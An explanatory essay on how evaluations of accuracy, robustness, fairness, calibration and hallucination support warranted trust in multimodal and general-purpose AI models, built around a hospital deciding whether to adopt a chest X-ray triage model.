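# Why trust in deploying multimodal and general-purpose AI models depends on rigorous evaluation

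## What is being tested, and what does trusting it mean?

Evaluation is the systematic gathering of evidence about how an AI system behaves. It ranges from a list of questions with an answer key to a months-long trial in a workplace. Developers use it to compare versions of a model, buyers to choose between products, and governments to decide what to permit. On one common view, nobody has good reason to trust an advanced AI model in use until someone has tested its accuracy (the share of its outputs that are correct), its robustness (how well its performance holds when inputs or conditions change) and its fairness (the absence of unjustified differences in how it treats or serves groups of people). NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework from the US standards agency, comes close to this view, treating validity and reliability as a necessary condition of trustworthiness,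 and accuracy and robustness as contributors to it.

Suppose a hospital is considering a model that reads chest X-rays together with doctors' referral notes, which might mention a fever, a fall or years of smoking. The model would draft a short finding for each patient and move suspected emergencies, such as a collapsed lung, to the top of the queue. A radiologist would still read every image. The vendor cites a high score on a public test, and the hospital has to decide whether that is reason enough to use the model.

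### The model and the system around it

The model is the trained network, which takes in an image or some text and produces an output. The hospital would deploy a whole system, which also includes the vendor's written instructions to the model, the software that fetches the X-ray and the note, filters that block certain outputs, a screen, and the radiologists who look at it. Any of these can change the results while the model stays the same. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, found that the exact form of the prompt could change one model's accuracy on one task from 30% to 80%. They chose to test models rather than finished systems, so they gave every model prompts of the same form. That is a sensible way to compare models, but the results are less useful to a hospital whose vendor has written quite different prompts.

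The gap is wider for agents, models that use software tools to carry out a series of actions. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) found that an agent's scaffold, the program that runs it, has a large effect on both accuracy and cost. Comparisons across scaffolds are rare.

The hospital's model is multimodal, meaning that it takes in or produces more than one kind of data. Specifically, it is a vision-language model, which takes images and text and returns text. Other multimodal models handle more kinds of data, such as the one described in Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash*, which accepts text, images, audio and video and produces video with sound.

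An AGI-oriented model is one built to handle any intellectual task, as a step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is an example. In a video demonstration it formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), and OpenAI says it can also lay out a circuit board and fill in a draft tax return. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. For a tester, the label matters less than the range of tasks, because nobody can write down what Astra is for in the way the hospital can for its model. Amelia Glaese, a research vice-president at OpenAI, told reporters that people must be able to trust models more as they do more on their own.

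### Kinds of evaluation

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and people use it mainly to compare models. MMMU-Pro has 1,730 multiple-choice questions that combine images and text, each with ten options. In adversarial testing, testers look for failures by trying to trick or break the system. Some benchmarks use a fixed set of such tricks. *VHELM* (2024), a broad test of vision-language models, includes one that hides harmful instructions inside pictures. Nearly all the models resisted it, though other researchers had recently broken vision-language models by other means.

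In expert grading, specialists judge the outputs or write the criteria for judging them. OpenAI's HealthBench, for example, has 5,000 health conversations and scoring guides written by physicians. When the testing firm Artificial Analysis runs it, however, a language model applies those guides, so the physicians don't judge the outputs directly. A trial with users measures what people do with the system. The hospital could compare radiologists working with and without the model's drafts, and might find that accurate drafts slow them down.

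Monitoring after release continues the testing once real patients are involved. It matters because conditions change, such as when the hospital buys a new X-ray machine, and because no earlier test covers everything. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

Benchmarks get most of the public attention, partly because they are cheap. *VHELM* used no human graders, to keep its runs fast, inexpensive and consistent.

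### From one answer to a score

*VHELM* shows how a benchmark score is calculated. The model receives a picture and a question, and is told to give only the letter of the correct answer, (a) yes or (b) no. A program compares the output with the stored answer and scores it 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. It then averages the scores over up to 1,000 questions drawn at random from the dataset, so 830 matches in 1,000 give an accuracy of 83%. Models are ranked by their win rate, which is the chance that a model outscores another model picked at random.

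The rule for matching a model's output to the correct answer can affect the score more than one would guess. IDEFICS, an open model with 80 billion parameters, scored about 0.1% on a set of questions about everyday photographs, while OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 84%. But when the task was to write captions, which another model graded from 1 to 5, IDEFICS received 2.2 and GPT-4o about 3.0. A model that couldn't interpret photographs at all would be unlikely to score 2.2. When the researchers read the outputs, they found that open models often wrote long sentences despite being told to give a single option. The 0.1% probably reflects a failure to follow the format at least as much as a failure to read the image. Failing to follow the format is a real defect in a product that must pass its answers to other software, but a reader of the table would assume that the model couldn't understand the photographs.

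A composite score also depends on how someone chose to weight its parts. The Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a widely used ranking, is a weighted average of nine evaluations. Two of them count for 10% each: HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 expert-level academic questions, and Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks that a model completes by typing commands into a computer. Answering one more academic question correctly therefore adds 0.01 points to an index out of 100, while solving one more computer task on all three attempts adds about 0.15. These weights may well be reasonable, but they reflect somebody's view of what matters, and a hospital's view would be different.

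### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) starts from a definition of trust between people, in which A trusts B if A believes that B will act in A's best interest and accepts being vulnerable to B's actions. The paper carries over two requirements to AI. First, the person trusting the model must have something to lose, as a loan officer does when relying on an AI credit score for a borrower who may default. Second, the commitment must be explicit, since people can trust a model with one thing and not with another. "The model is good at radiology" is too vague to be a commitment. Once a hospital had decided how many misses it would tolerate, it could check a claim that the model moves X-rays showing a collapsed lung to the top of the queue, for patients of any age and on every machine the hospital owns.

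Trustworthiness is the system's ability to keep the commitment, whatever anyone believes about it. Reliance is a behaviour, such as a radiologist acting on the model's output. She may do so without trusting the model, because the queue is long and the department's rules require her to work through it in the model's order.

People's beliefs about a system can change without much change in how they use it. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke with an expert system, an early kind of decision aid. Information about the system helped people judge its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. This is one old study of an old technology, but it suggests that if a hospital gives its radiologists a page of test results, it may correct their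 beliefs about a model without much changing what they do.

Over-trust is a belief that the system is more trustworthy than it is, and under-trust is the reverse. Over-trust leads to misuse. Early studies found that people followed computer advice even when it was plainly wrong, a tendency researchers named automation bias. A radiologist might hurry through images that the model had ranked as routine and miss a collapsed lung. Under-trust leads to disuse, which can also cause harm. Mehrotra and colleagues mention a train accident in Baltimore that happened partly because operators were reluctant to rely on their control systems. A radiologist who has learned to ignore the model's alarms will ignore the correct ones too, which delays the patient's care.

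Both errors differ from a simple absence of trust. Jacovi and colleagues distinguish that absence from distrust, which involves a belief that the system may act against one's interests. A hospital that has seen no evidence about a model simply lacks trust in it. Whether the hospital can properly move to warranted trust, meaning trust caused by the system's trustworthiness, depends on evidence.

### From one accuracy figure to several properties

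For years, most language model benchmarks provided rather thin evidence of this kind. They reported one main number per task, usually accuracy, and developers chose which tasks to report. Liang and colleagues at Stanford found that some prominent models had no tests in common. Their project, HELM, ran 30 models on 16 core tasks under the same conditions. The average model previously had results on 17.9% of those tasks, and HELM raised that to 96%. For each task, they also tried to measure seven properties: accuracy, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity, efficiency and calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. They were able to measure 98 of the 112 combinations of task and property.

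The more accurate models were generally also more robust and fair, but there were exceptions, which is why robustness and fairness need to be measured too. TNLG v2, a large model, was the third most accurate on questions about stories, at 72.6%, but its accuracy fell to 38.9% when the researchers introduced changes such as typing errors into the text. OPT, another large model, was the best at predicting the text of tweets that included African American English, yet it predicted that dialect markedly worse than it predicted White English.

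*VHELM* extended the approach to vision-language models in 2024, testing 22 models on nine properties using 21 existing datasets. No model led on every property. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o scored highest on robustness but did less well on bias. Smaller, cheaper models stayed competitive on most properties but did worse on bias. Claude 3 Haiku gave the correct response to 8% of questions that invited a stereotype, compared with 58.7% for the larger Claude 3 Opus. A buyer who chose Haiku for its general scores would have missed this weakness. The models showed no large gaps in fairness between regions or dialects, but the researchers doubted that existing benchmarks truly test fairness.

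Neither project is still in active development. *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) introduced a lighter version of Stanford's HELM for general capabilities a year after the original. According to HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, the project stopped adding new evaluations to its leaderboards on 1 June 2026.

No single project has taken HELM's place. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* covers agents. It began with 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks and tracks cost as well as accuracy. For general comparison, many people use the Intelligence Index, which Artificial Analysis (2026) shifted towards agents' tasks in June. The index mainly tests English text, although some questions include images, and the firm reports visual reasoning separately. None of its nine evaluations compares how well a model serves different groups of people. Safety has many benchmarks, but *AISafetyBenchExplorer*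 (2026), a catalogue of them, finds that the field is fragmented and that readers must check what each metric means and how it is calculated before comparing results.

The newer instruments also fail in ways that are hard to see. For example, a cost figure that counts a call twice looks like any other cost figure. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) identified four errors in agent evaluations from public records, without running an agent. Three were in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, whose maintainers reproduced them and added disclosures within five weeks.

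Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* lists a test on health conversations, another on long medical records and several with images, but none in which a model reads a chest X-ray alongside a referral note, as the hospital needs. The vendor's high score, whatever its source, is probably for some other task.

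## Why should trust depend on evaluation?

The hospital's purchasing committee has reason to care that the model has no results for the hospital's own task, even though hospitals buy plenty of equipment that nobody on the staff has tested.

1. Using the system exposes people to harm if the system breaks a commitment, such as the commitment to move collapsed lungs to the top of the queue.
2. Trust in that commitment is warranted only if the system's real ability to keep it causes the trust.
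3. In an opaque learned model, one whose inner workings nobody can follow well enough to predict its outputs, that ability shows mainly in behaviour.
4. Behaviour is a good guide to ability only if somebody observes it under conditions in which a system without the ability would probably fail.
5. So warranted trust in such a model requires a test scheme that is itself trustworthy.

Few people would dispute the first premise, though it limits the argument to cases where somebody has something to lose. Someone who asks a chatbot for a limerick risks very little and so needs little evidence. NTIA's *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024), part of a US government report on AI assurance, records a similar view among commenters, who saw a stronger case for independent evaluation when systems were riskier. The third premise describes current technology and could stop being true.

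Some philosophers object to the word "trust" because they hold that trust requires something beyond reliance, which a machine cannot supply. The philosopher Juan Manuel Durán and a co-author review this dispute. It matters less here because anyone who dislikes the word can replace "warranted trust" with "good reason to rely" and the premises still hold.

### From a commitment to a test scheme

Premises 2 to 4 draw most on *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, in which Jacovi and colleagues call the commitment a contract and use an example to show why it must be explicit. Two models each answer a yes-or-no question correctly half the time. The first guesses at random. The second is right more often about some groups of people than about others, and an explanation of its behaviour reveals which groups. A user can then trust the second model on the cases it handles well, even though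 its overall accuracy is no better than the first's. Trust that a model is correct therefore depends on knowing which of its answers are likely to be right. For the hospital, one overall accuracy figure is a poor contract if the model does much worse on images from the old portable machine.

A causal test separates warranted from unwarranted trust. A radiologist's trust in a model is warranted only if it would change when someone secretly made the model better or worse. Jacovi and colleagues apply this test to a polished interface. A vendor with a large budget tends to produce both a good model and a polished interface, but a radiologist who trusts the model because of its interface would go on trusting it if the model got worse. Her trust is therefore unwarranted even if the model is excellent. Jacovi and colleagues cite a study by Ghassemi and others in which an interface raised doctors'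 confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy.

A hospital could run this causal test by measuring how much its radiologists trust the model on archived images, swapping in a deliberately weakened version, and measuring again. Jacovi and colleagues propose this procedure and note that methods for telling warranted from unwarranted trust are underdeveloped.

Warranted trust can come from two sources. One is the model's reasoning, and trust based on it is called intrinsic. A patient trusts a doctor in a similar way when the doctor cites respectable studies for a diagnosis. Intrinsic trust requires that the person understand how the model actually reached its output, and that this process match the person's existing idea of good reasoning. Both conditions are hard to meet. A small decision tree is easy to read, but someone who knows nothing about radiology cannot tell whether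 its steps for diagnosing a scan are sensible.

Extrinsic trust comes from behaviour, as when patients trust a doctor because of a long history of correct diagnoses or a degree from a strict medical school. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that extrinsic trust is in essence "trust in the evaluation scheme". A degree from a school that passes everybody gives patients no reason to trust a doctor, even a very good one. So both the model and the evaluation scheme have to be trustworthy, and one does not guarantee the other.

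Under their high standard for the scheme, only a model that can keep the contract should be able to pass. No finite set of X-rays could literally meet this standard, because a poor model could always pass by luck. Their list of assumptions is easier to use. The test data must represent the cases the system will meet, the labels must be right, and conditions must not change much after testing. The metric must also represent the contract, so that passing implies the model can keep it. Each assumption can hold to a greater or lesser degree, and trust is better warranted the more fully they hold.

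Outsiders cannot judge an evaluation scheme they cannot see. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had not published the voluntary framework for testing frontier models that it finalised in August. The public would learn little from a model's pass under that framework, however good the tests were. NTIA notes that where standards lag behind the need for testing, evaluators have to earn trust through their criteria and methodology, which seems hard to do without disclosing them.

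### A reliable system and evidence of its reliability

NIST calls being "valid and reliable" a necessary condition of trustworthiness, but this alone doesn't show that trust should depend on evaluation, because a system can meet the condition without anybody knowing. NIST takes its definition of reliability from an international standard, which describes it as an item's ability to work as required, without failing, over a set period and under set conditions. An X-ray model could have that ability on the day the vendor finished it, before anyone had tested it.

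An AI system has to be evaluated before anyone can call it valid, because NIST defines validation as "confirmation, through the provision of objective evidence" that a system meets the requirements of a specific intended use. The evidence has to concern that use, so a score on medical exam questions would not validate a model that sorts a queue of X-rays.

But NIST defines validation, not validity, so the condition has two possible readings. If "valid" means validated, evidence is part of trustworthiness itself. If it means fit for purpose, a system can be valid without anyone knowing it, and evidence matters because people need it to find out. The second reading fits better with Jacovi and colleagues' view of trustworthiness as an ability. In practice the difference is small. NIST says that people often assess deployed systems through ongoing testing or monitoring, and that accuracy figures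 should always come with realistic test sets that represent expected use.

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is voluntary and carries a notice that a revised version is in progress. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. None of these topics bears on the condition that a system be valid and reliable, but removing them could well affect the passages on fairness. In April 2026 the agency released a concept note for a companion profile on critical infrastructure, according to NIST's page on the framework. NIST's topic page on artificial intelligence is now titled "Super intelligence", following a presidential order on terminology that *AI by any other name?* (Dickey, 2026) describes. At the end of September the topic page still listed the framework under its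 old name.

### Reliability without inspection

Philosophers of science have faced the same problem with computer simulations, which involve too many steps for anyone to check. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) answer it with computational reliabilism, which adapts a theory by the philosopher Alvin Goldman. Goldman held that a belief is justified if it results from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In his example, a reliable espresso machine that makes a good cup today is more likely to make another tomorrow than a bad machine that made one by luck. In the adapted version, a researcher is justified in believing a result if a reliable simulation produced it, even though she cannot follow the steps.

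Goldman's original theory threatens the argument for evaluation because it does not require anyone to show that the process is reliable. Under this theory, a hospital that bought an untested model would be justified in believing its findings if the model happened to be excellent. Durán and Formanek require more. The researcher does not have to check the steps inside the simulation, but she must have reasons for thinking it reliable, and the sources of those reasons must also be reliable. Their example is a well-known model of how neighbourhoods become segregated. If the program that generates its random starting positions isn't really random, nobody can trust the results, however good the rest of the model is.

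They name four sources of reliability. The first and strongest is verification and validation. The second is robustness analysis, which for them means building several different models of the same thing and checking whether their results agree. The third is a history of successful and unsuccessful uses, and the fourth is expert knowledge, which they consider rather weak by itself. They offer no measure of how much each source adds. The first two are kinds of evaluation, and so is the third if somebody kept a record.

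They also admit that they cannot say where the chain of reliable processes ends. Jacovi and colleagues face the same difficulty, since anyone who trusts a model because of a test needs grounds for trusting the test. The problem is less worrying when each link is easier to check than the one before, as is often the case. A radiologist who cannot follow how a neural network works can still check the labels on 200 test images and compare the patients' ages with those in her own hospital. This is less reassuring for tasks where even experts can't reliably grade the answers.

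Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the account to machine learning. He treats reliability as a propensity to give true outputs over an appropriate range of cases, so a good track record is only evidence of reliability. The evidence comes from technical performance, scientific practice, and the judgement of the communities that use the system. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) adds another indicator, complementarity, which concerns how much a person and an AI system gain by working together. This is close to what the hospital cares about, because a radiologist and the model will read each image together.

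Durán's main example is a warning about scores. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 ID photos to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure, meaning that, given one photo from each group, it would rank the pair correctly about 95% of the time. (Durán treats the figure as the share of faces classified correctly, which is slightly different.) When the researchers assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, accuracy fell to 48%, so the network had originally found some real pattern in the photos. Durán argues that, however accurate the network was, the researchers had no justification for believing anyone was a criminal because of their face.

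This is good evidence that a high score is not sufficient, but weaker evidence against evaluation as such, because the tests were narrow. Durán also wonders whether the network would stay accurate on a larger and more diverse set of photos. If it did, and it passed every further test anyone could think of, Goldman's theory would seem to support believing its outputs. Durán would still refuse, presumably because no scientific knowledge connects the shape of a mouth with crime. Requiring such knowledge may be too strict for a medical model, since a hospital could reasonably act on a sign that had proved reliable for years before anyone could explain it. But a claim that conflicts with everything else people know needs much more testing than one that fits.

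Other critics doubt that reliability is enough, even once it is established. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) notes that plain reliabilism would justify believing the outputs of many highly accurate algorithms, and argues that robustness matters as well. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) considers a doctor and a system that disagree about a treatment. Computational reliabilism suggests deferring to whichever is more reliable, but a past comparison might not settle the disagreement if the vendor has since updated the model or the patients have changed. *State of AI Ethics Report* (2022) discusses a medical version of the theory, finds the indicators of reliability unclear, and adds that good reason to believe an output may not be good reason to act on it. A radiologist might accept that the model is probably right about a routine image and still want to look at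 it before sending the patient home. Koskinen's *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI Based Science* draws the broadest conclusion, stated in its title, and discusses Durán and Formanek's account.

### Rival grounds for trust

If warranted trust could come from somewhere other than testing, the argument would fail. Several candidates turn out to be evaluation under another name.

A track record is the most natural basis for trust. Jacovi and colleagues count data from actual use among the ways to gain extrinsic trust, alongside test sets and expert opinion. A track record qualifies as evaluation if somebody records the outcomes, but without records it is only an impression. Suppose a radiologist who uses a model reads 50 images a day, and one in 200 shows a collapsed lung, so she sees one every four working days. If an update raised the model's miss rate from 5% to 15%, she would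 meet about one extra miss every 40 working days, and would quite likely put it down to chance. Her trust is warranted in a limited sense because it responds to the model's ability, but only a large drop or improvement would change it. Long success can even make people less watchful. Mehrotra and colleagues describe early work by Knee and Schryver, who thought that consistent performance on tasks an operator did not fully understand could encourage "blind reliance".

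An expert's endorsement is second-hand evaluation if the expert examined the system, and reputation if not. Either way, the hospital must trust the expert, which is trust between people and raises questions about competence and motive. The same is true of trust in the developer, which Jacovi and colleagues also treat as trust between people, outside their definition of warranted trust. A developer's good reputation may be a sensible reason to shortlist its model, but that reputation is based on all its products rather than the one the hospital is buying.

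If a contract makes the vendor liable for missed emergencies, the vendor has a reason to test its system and the hospital may have a reason to sign. But the contract does not by itself help a patient whose collapsed lung the system misses. A low insurance premium is evidence about the system only if the insurer based the price on evidence. Liability can also depend on testing, because a hospital cannot hold its vendor to a promised miss rate unless someone measures that rate. NTIA observes that checking a specific claim about a system lends itself to yes-or-no findings, and that consumer protection law often provides remedies for false claims.

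Interpretability, the attempt to understand what happens inside a model, is a more serious alternative to evaluation because it could support intrinsic trust. One tool, LIME, highlights the features behind a single prediction. If a model predicts flu, LIME may show that sneezing and headache counted towards the prediction and the absence of fatigue counted against it. Durán objects that justifying an output by pointing to the functions that produced it is circular. That objection seems too hasty, because an explanation could reveal that a model was recognising collapsed lungs by the tube doctors insert to treat them. The hospital would then have learned something important, perhaps sooner than from any evaluation score.

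But an explanation supports intrinsic trust only if it describes the model's real reasoning, and a plausible explanation may not. LIME, for instance, explains a prediction by fitting a simpler model that imitates the original near that case. Somebody has to test whether the imitation is faithful. So interpretability offers a different kind of evidence, but for now it depends on evaluating the explanations.

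Formal proof is the only ground for trust that clearly isn't a form of evaluation. Mathematicians can prove a statement about every natural number without checking each one, and a proof about a program can cover every input in a stated range. But someone must first state exactly what the program is supposed to do. That is possible for a rule that the software must never file one patient's finding in another patient's record, but nobody knows how to define mathematically what makes an image show a collapsed lung. Durán and Formanek distinguish between verification, which is checking that a program correctly carries out its mathematical model, and validation, which is checking that the model fits the world. A proof can settle verification, but validation requires somebody to look at patients.

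### Using a system before trusting it

People plainly rely on systems that nobody has tested for the purpose, so evaluation is not a condition of trust in the ordinary sense. Jacovi and colleagues cite an experiment by Kaur and others in which even data scientists developed unwarranted trust, despite some understanding of the mathematics involved. The argument for evaluation concerns whether people have good reason for their trust, and it holds even if many of them trust without one. A good outcome doesn't show that they had good reason either. A hospital that skips the tests and gets an excellent model has been lucky, and has no way of knowing whether the model will still be excellent after the next update.

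Test results can also make people more willing to use a system. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 2008 study of a combat identification aid in which people who did not know how reliable the aid was trusted it and relied on it less than people who did. Skipping evaluation may therefore discourage people from using a good system, as well as leaving a bad one in use.

The second objection, which is harder to answer, is that some evidence can come only from deployment. Nobody can fully reproduce in advance how tired radiologists will treat the model's drafts. If the hospital needed warranted trust before it could deploy the model, and evidence from deployment before its trust was warranted, it could never deploy the model.

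Deployment requires acceptable risk rather than warranted trust. A hospital could run the model on incoming X-rays for a month with its outputs hidden, then show radiologists its drafts while keeping the queue in its old order, and let the model reorder the queue only if the results were good. This is the idea behind staged release. NIST likewise says that deployment decisions should weigh trustworthiness together with relative risks, costs and benefits. A clinic with no radiologist at night might reasonably accept less evidence than a teaching hospital, because its alternative is worse.

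Earlier tests are still needed once a model is in use. Jacovi and colleagues regard cases from real use as the most realistic evidence, but nobody controls which cases turn up. A test set can include 300 collapsed lungs, half of them in patients over 80, while the radiologist in the earlier example would need more than four years to see 300 cases.

Warranted trust does seem to require evaluation when a model is opaque and no proof covers the commitment, if informal experience counts as a weak form of evaluation. Better interpretability could change this. But evaluation is not sufficient, because it may be poor, or it may test one commitment and omit another, such as privacy. Even a good evaluation may have no effect on anyone's trust. A committee could file an excellent validation study unread and buy the model because the demonstration was impressive. The members' trust would then be unwarranted,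 and they would probably also leave unread a later study showing that the model had got worse.

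## What do tests of accuracy, robustness and fairness measure?

A committee that did read its validation study would probably look first for the accuracy figure, which is nearly useless for a rare condition. If one X-ray in 200 shows a collapsed lung, a model that never flags one is 99.5% accurate but misses every case.

### Misses and false alarms

Testers therefore count two kinds of error separately. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of patients with the condition who are missed. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of patients without the condition who trigger a false alarm. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that are correct, is also useful.

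Suppose a model has an FNR of 20% and an FPR of 5%. Among 1,000 patients, it finds four of the five collapsed lungs and raises about 50 false alarms. Its accuracy is about 95%, lower than that of the model that never raises an alarm, and its PPV is only 7%. The hospital might still want it, since opening 54 images early does little harm compared with leaving a collapsed lung in the queue. But radiologists may start to ignore the alarms if thirteen out of fourteen are false.

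NIST recommends that measures of accuracy consider both false positive and false negative rates, and adds that some types of failure cause more harm than others. Many benchmarks for general-purpose models cannot separate the two kinds of error, because their open-ended questions don't ask whether a condition is present. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), for example, has 161 tasks in which a model must interpret scientific images, and it counts every wrong answer equally, regardless of how much harm the error could cause. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led in November with 64%, counting only tasks it answered correctly in all three runs.

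### Calibration

Errors do less damage when the model has marked them as doubtful. A radiologist can check the uncertain drafts first, provided that the stated confidence means something. To measure this, testers sort the outputs into bins by stated confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its actual accuracy:

calibration error = sum over bins of (outputs in the bin ÷ all outputs) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

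Suppose the hospital's model drafts 1,000 findings. It assigns 95% confidence to 600 of them, of which 90% are correct, and 70% confidence to the other 400, of which 60% are correct. The model is somewhat overconfident, with a calibration error of 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

A low calibration error doesn't guarantee that the confidence figures are useful. The model in this example is right 78% of the time overall. If it stated 78% confidence in every draft, its calibration error would be zero, but the figures wouldn't help a radiologist decide which drafts to check. The Brier score penalizes this lack of information. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, with 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. The overconfident model scores 0.156 and the one that always states 78% scores 0.172. A radiologist would also prefer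 the overconfident model.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) define both measures for agents. They subtract each from 1 so that higher is better, and use only the Brier score in their summary of how predictable an agent is.

### Knowing and guessing

A model can also decline to answer. If a test rewards only correct answers, a model never gains by declining, because even a wild guess has some chance of being right. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that penalises wrong answers. The current version has 3,000 short factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering, hard enough that only an expert would know the answers. The model works from memory, without a search tool, and is told to answer only if it is confident.

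A second model then sorts each response into one of four classes. One question asks for the heating value of a type of coke, and the right answer is 24.8. An answer of 25 is partially correct, 28.0 is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted. The firm calculates the hallucination rate from these classes:

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

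This formula leaves out correct answers, so the rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model failed to answer correctly. A rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of the model's answers are false.

That 59% is for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Its accuracy in the same November results was second only to that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, but it often guessed when it lacked the answer. By contrast, Google's Gemini 4 Argon answered only 48% of the questions correctly but had a hallucination rate of 4%, as Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) shows.

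The firm also publishes a net score, the number of correct answers minus the number of incorrect ones, per 100 questions. Any two of the three figures are enough to calculate the third. The table does this for four models, using the October results and, for Claude Fable 5.2, the current leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The table's last column leaves out partially correct answers.

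| Model | Correct, per 100 questions | Incorrect | Partial or declined | Hallucination rate | Chance that an answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 4 | 38 | 11% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% | 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | about 57% | 13% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the best net score, 67, because there are few questions it can't get right, although it guesses wrongly on more than half of those. The last column matters most to someone who has just received an answer, and there Fable does better than Claude Opus 5.5 but three times worse than Argon.

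The net score treats one wrong answer as cancelling one right answer, but other weightings are possible. Suppose a wrong answer is k times as bad as a right one is good. A model that is right with probability q then gains on average by answering only if q is greater than k ÷ (k + 1). If k is 0, as in a plain accuracy score, the model should always guess. If k is 1, it should answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong. A hospital that set k at 9 would want answers only above 90% confidence. With that penalty, Argon would lead the four models with a score of about 29, and Fable would fall to about −29. This rescoring is a little unfair to Fable, which might well decline more often if its instructions mentioned the higher penalty.

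Knowledge and guessing can also change separately from one model to the next. In September, Gemini 4 Argon's accuracy was five points lower than that of Google's earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. But Argon hallucinated less, which Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives as one reason for its much higher score on the firm's overall index. The whole field has improved quickly since the 2025 results that Jackson and colleagues reported, in which the highest net score was 4.8 and a model that declined every question would have come fourth out of 36.

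Hallucination rates are easy to compare wrongly. Artificial Analysis put Argon's rate at 15% in September and 4% a month later, after a new version of the test removed questions that had become too easy or were public, added new ones and corrected ambiguous ones (Artificial Analysis, 2026). GPT-6 Astra's rate hardly moved, from 51% to 50%. The effort setting also matters, since Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort. Developers' own figures can change too. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, reported that OpenAI had revised some of GPT-6 Astra's results upwards and kept changing others after the launch.

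A low rate isn't impressive by itself either. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%, one of the three lowest on the current leaderboard. The test also allows no searching, so it is only indirect evidence about a product that looks things up before it answers.

### Robustness

To measure robustness, testers usually run a model on the same tasks twice, once normally and once with something changed, and divide the accuracies:

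robustness ratio = accuracy under the change ÷ baseline accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues cap the ratio at 1, so an agent gets no extra credit for doing better under the change. TNLG v2's accuracy fell from 72.6% to 38.9% in HELM's tests, which gives a ratio of 0.54.

Readers need the baseline accuracy to interpret the ratio. A model that drops from 40% to 38% scores 0.95 and one that drops from 90% to 81% scores 0.90, but most people would prefer the second. A model can also score 1 even though many of its answers change. If rewording the referral note made 50 of 1,000 findings wrong and corrected 50 others, accuracy would stay the same, but 100 patients would get a different result. AA-Symmetry, part of a decision-making index from Artificial Analysis, avoids this problem by checking whether a model's decision holds when someone moves or rewords the options, or negates the question. For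 example, a model that finds a collapsed lung should not also agree that the lungs are fully inflated.

The formula doesn't specify the kind of change, and different kinds need quite different tests. The mildest is natural variation, where the right answer stays the same. For example, someone writes "SOB" in the referral note instead of "short of breath", or the patient stands at a slight angle. For agents, Rabanser and colleagues reword instructions, reorder database fields and make tools time out. Such tests are fairly easy to make, because a program can produce the changed versions from an existing test and keep the old answer key.

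Testing a model on a changed population is harder, because somebody has to collect and label images from different patients. Microsoft's *Frontiers of multimodal learning* reports that CLIP, an early vision-language model, recognised pacifiers 92.9% of the time when there was a baby in the picture and 30.8% of the time when there wasn't. Maps of the parts of the image that influenced the model showed that it often relied on the baby's face or the background. Measuring this gap required pictures of pacifiers without babies, such as on shop shelves or under sofas, because blurring or cropping the baby pictures would not have revealed it. An X-ray model that recognised collapsed lungs by the treatment tube would similarly fail on patients who had not yet been treated.

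Population tests are also harder to interpret. If accuracy falls from 92% to 85% at a second hospital, the model may have relied on features peculiar to the first hospital's images, or the second hospital's patients may be harder to diagnose. Testing radiologists on the same two sets of images would help to distinguish these explanations.

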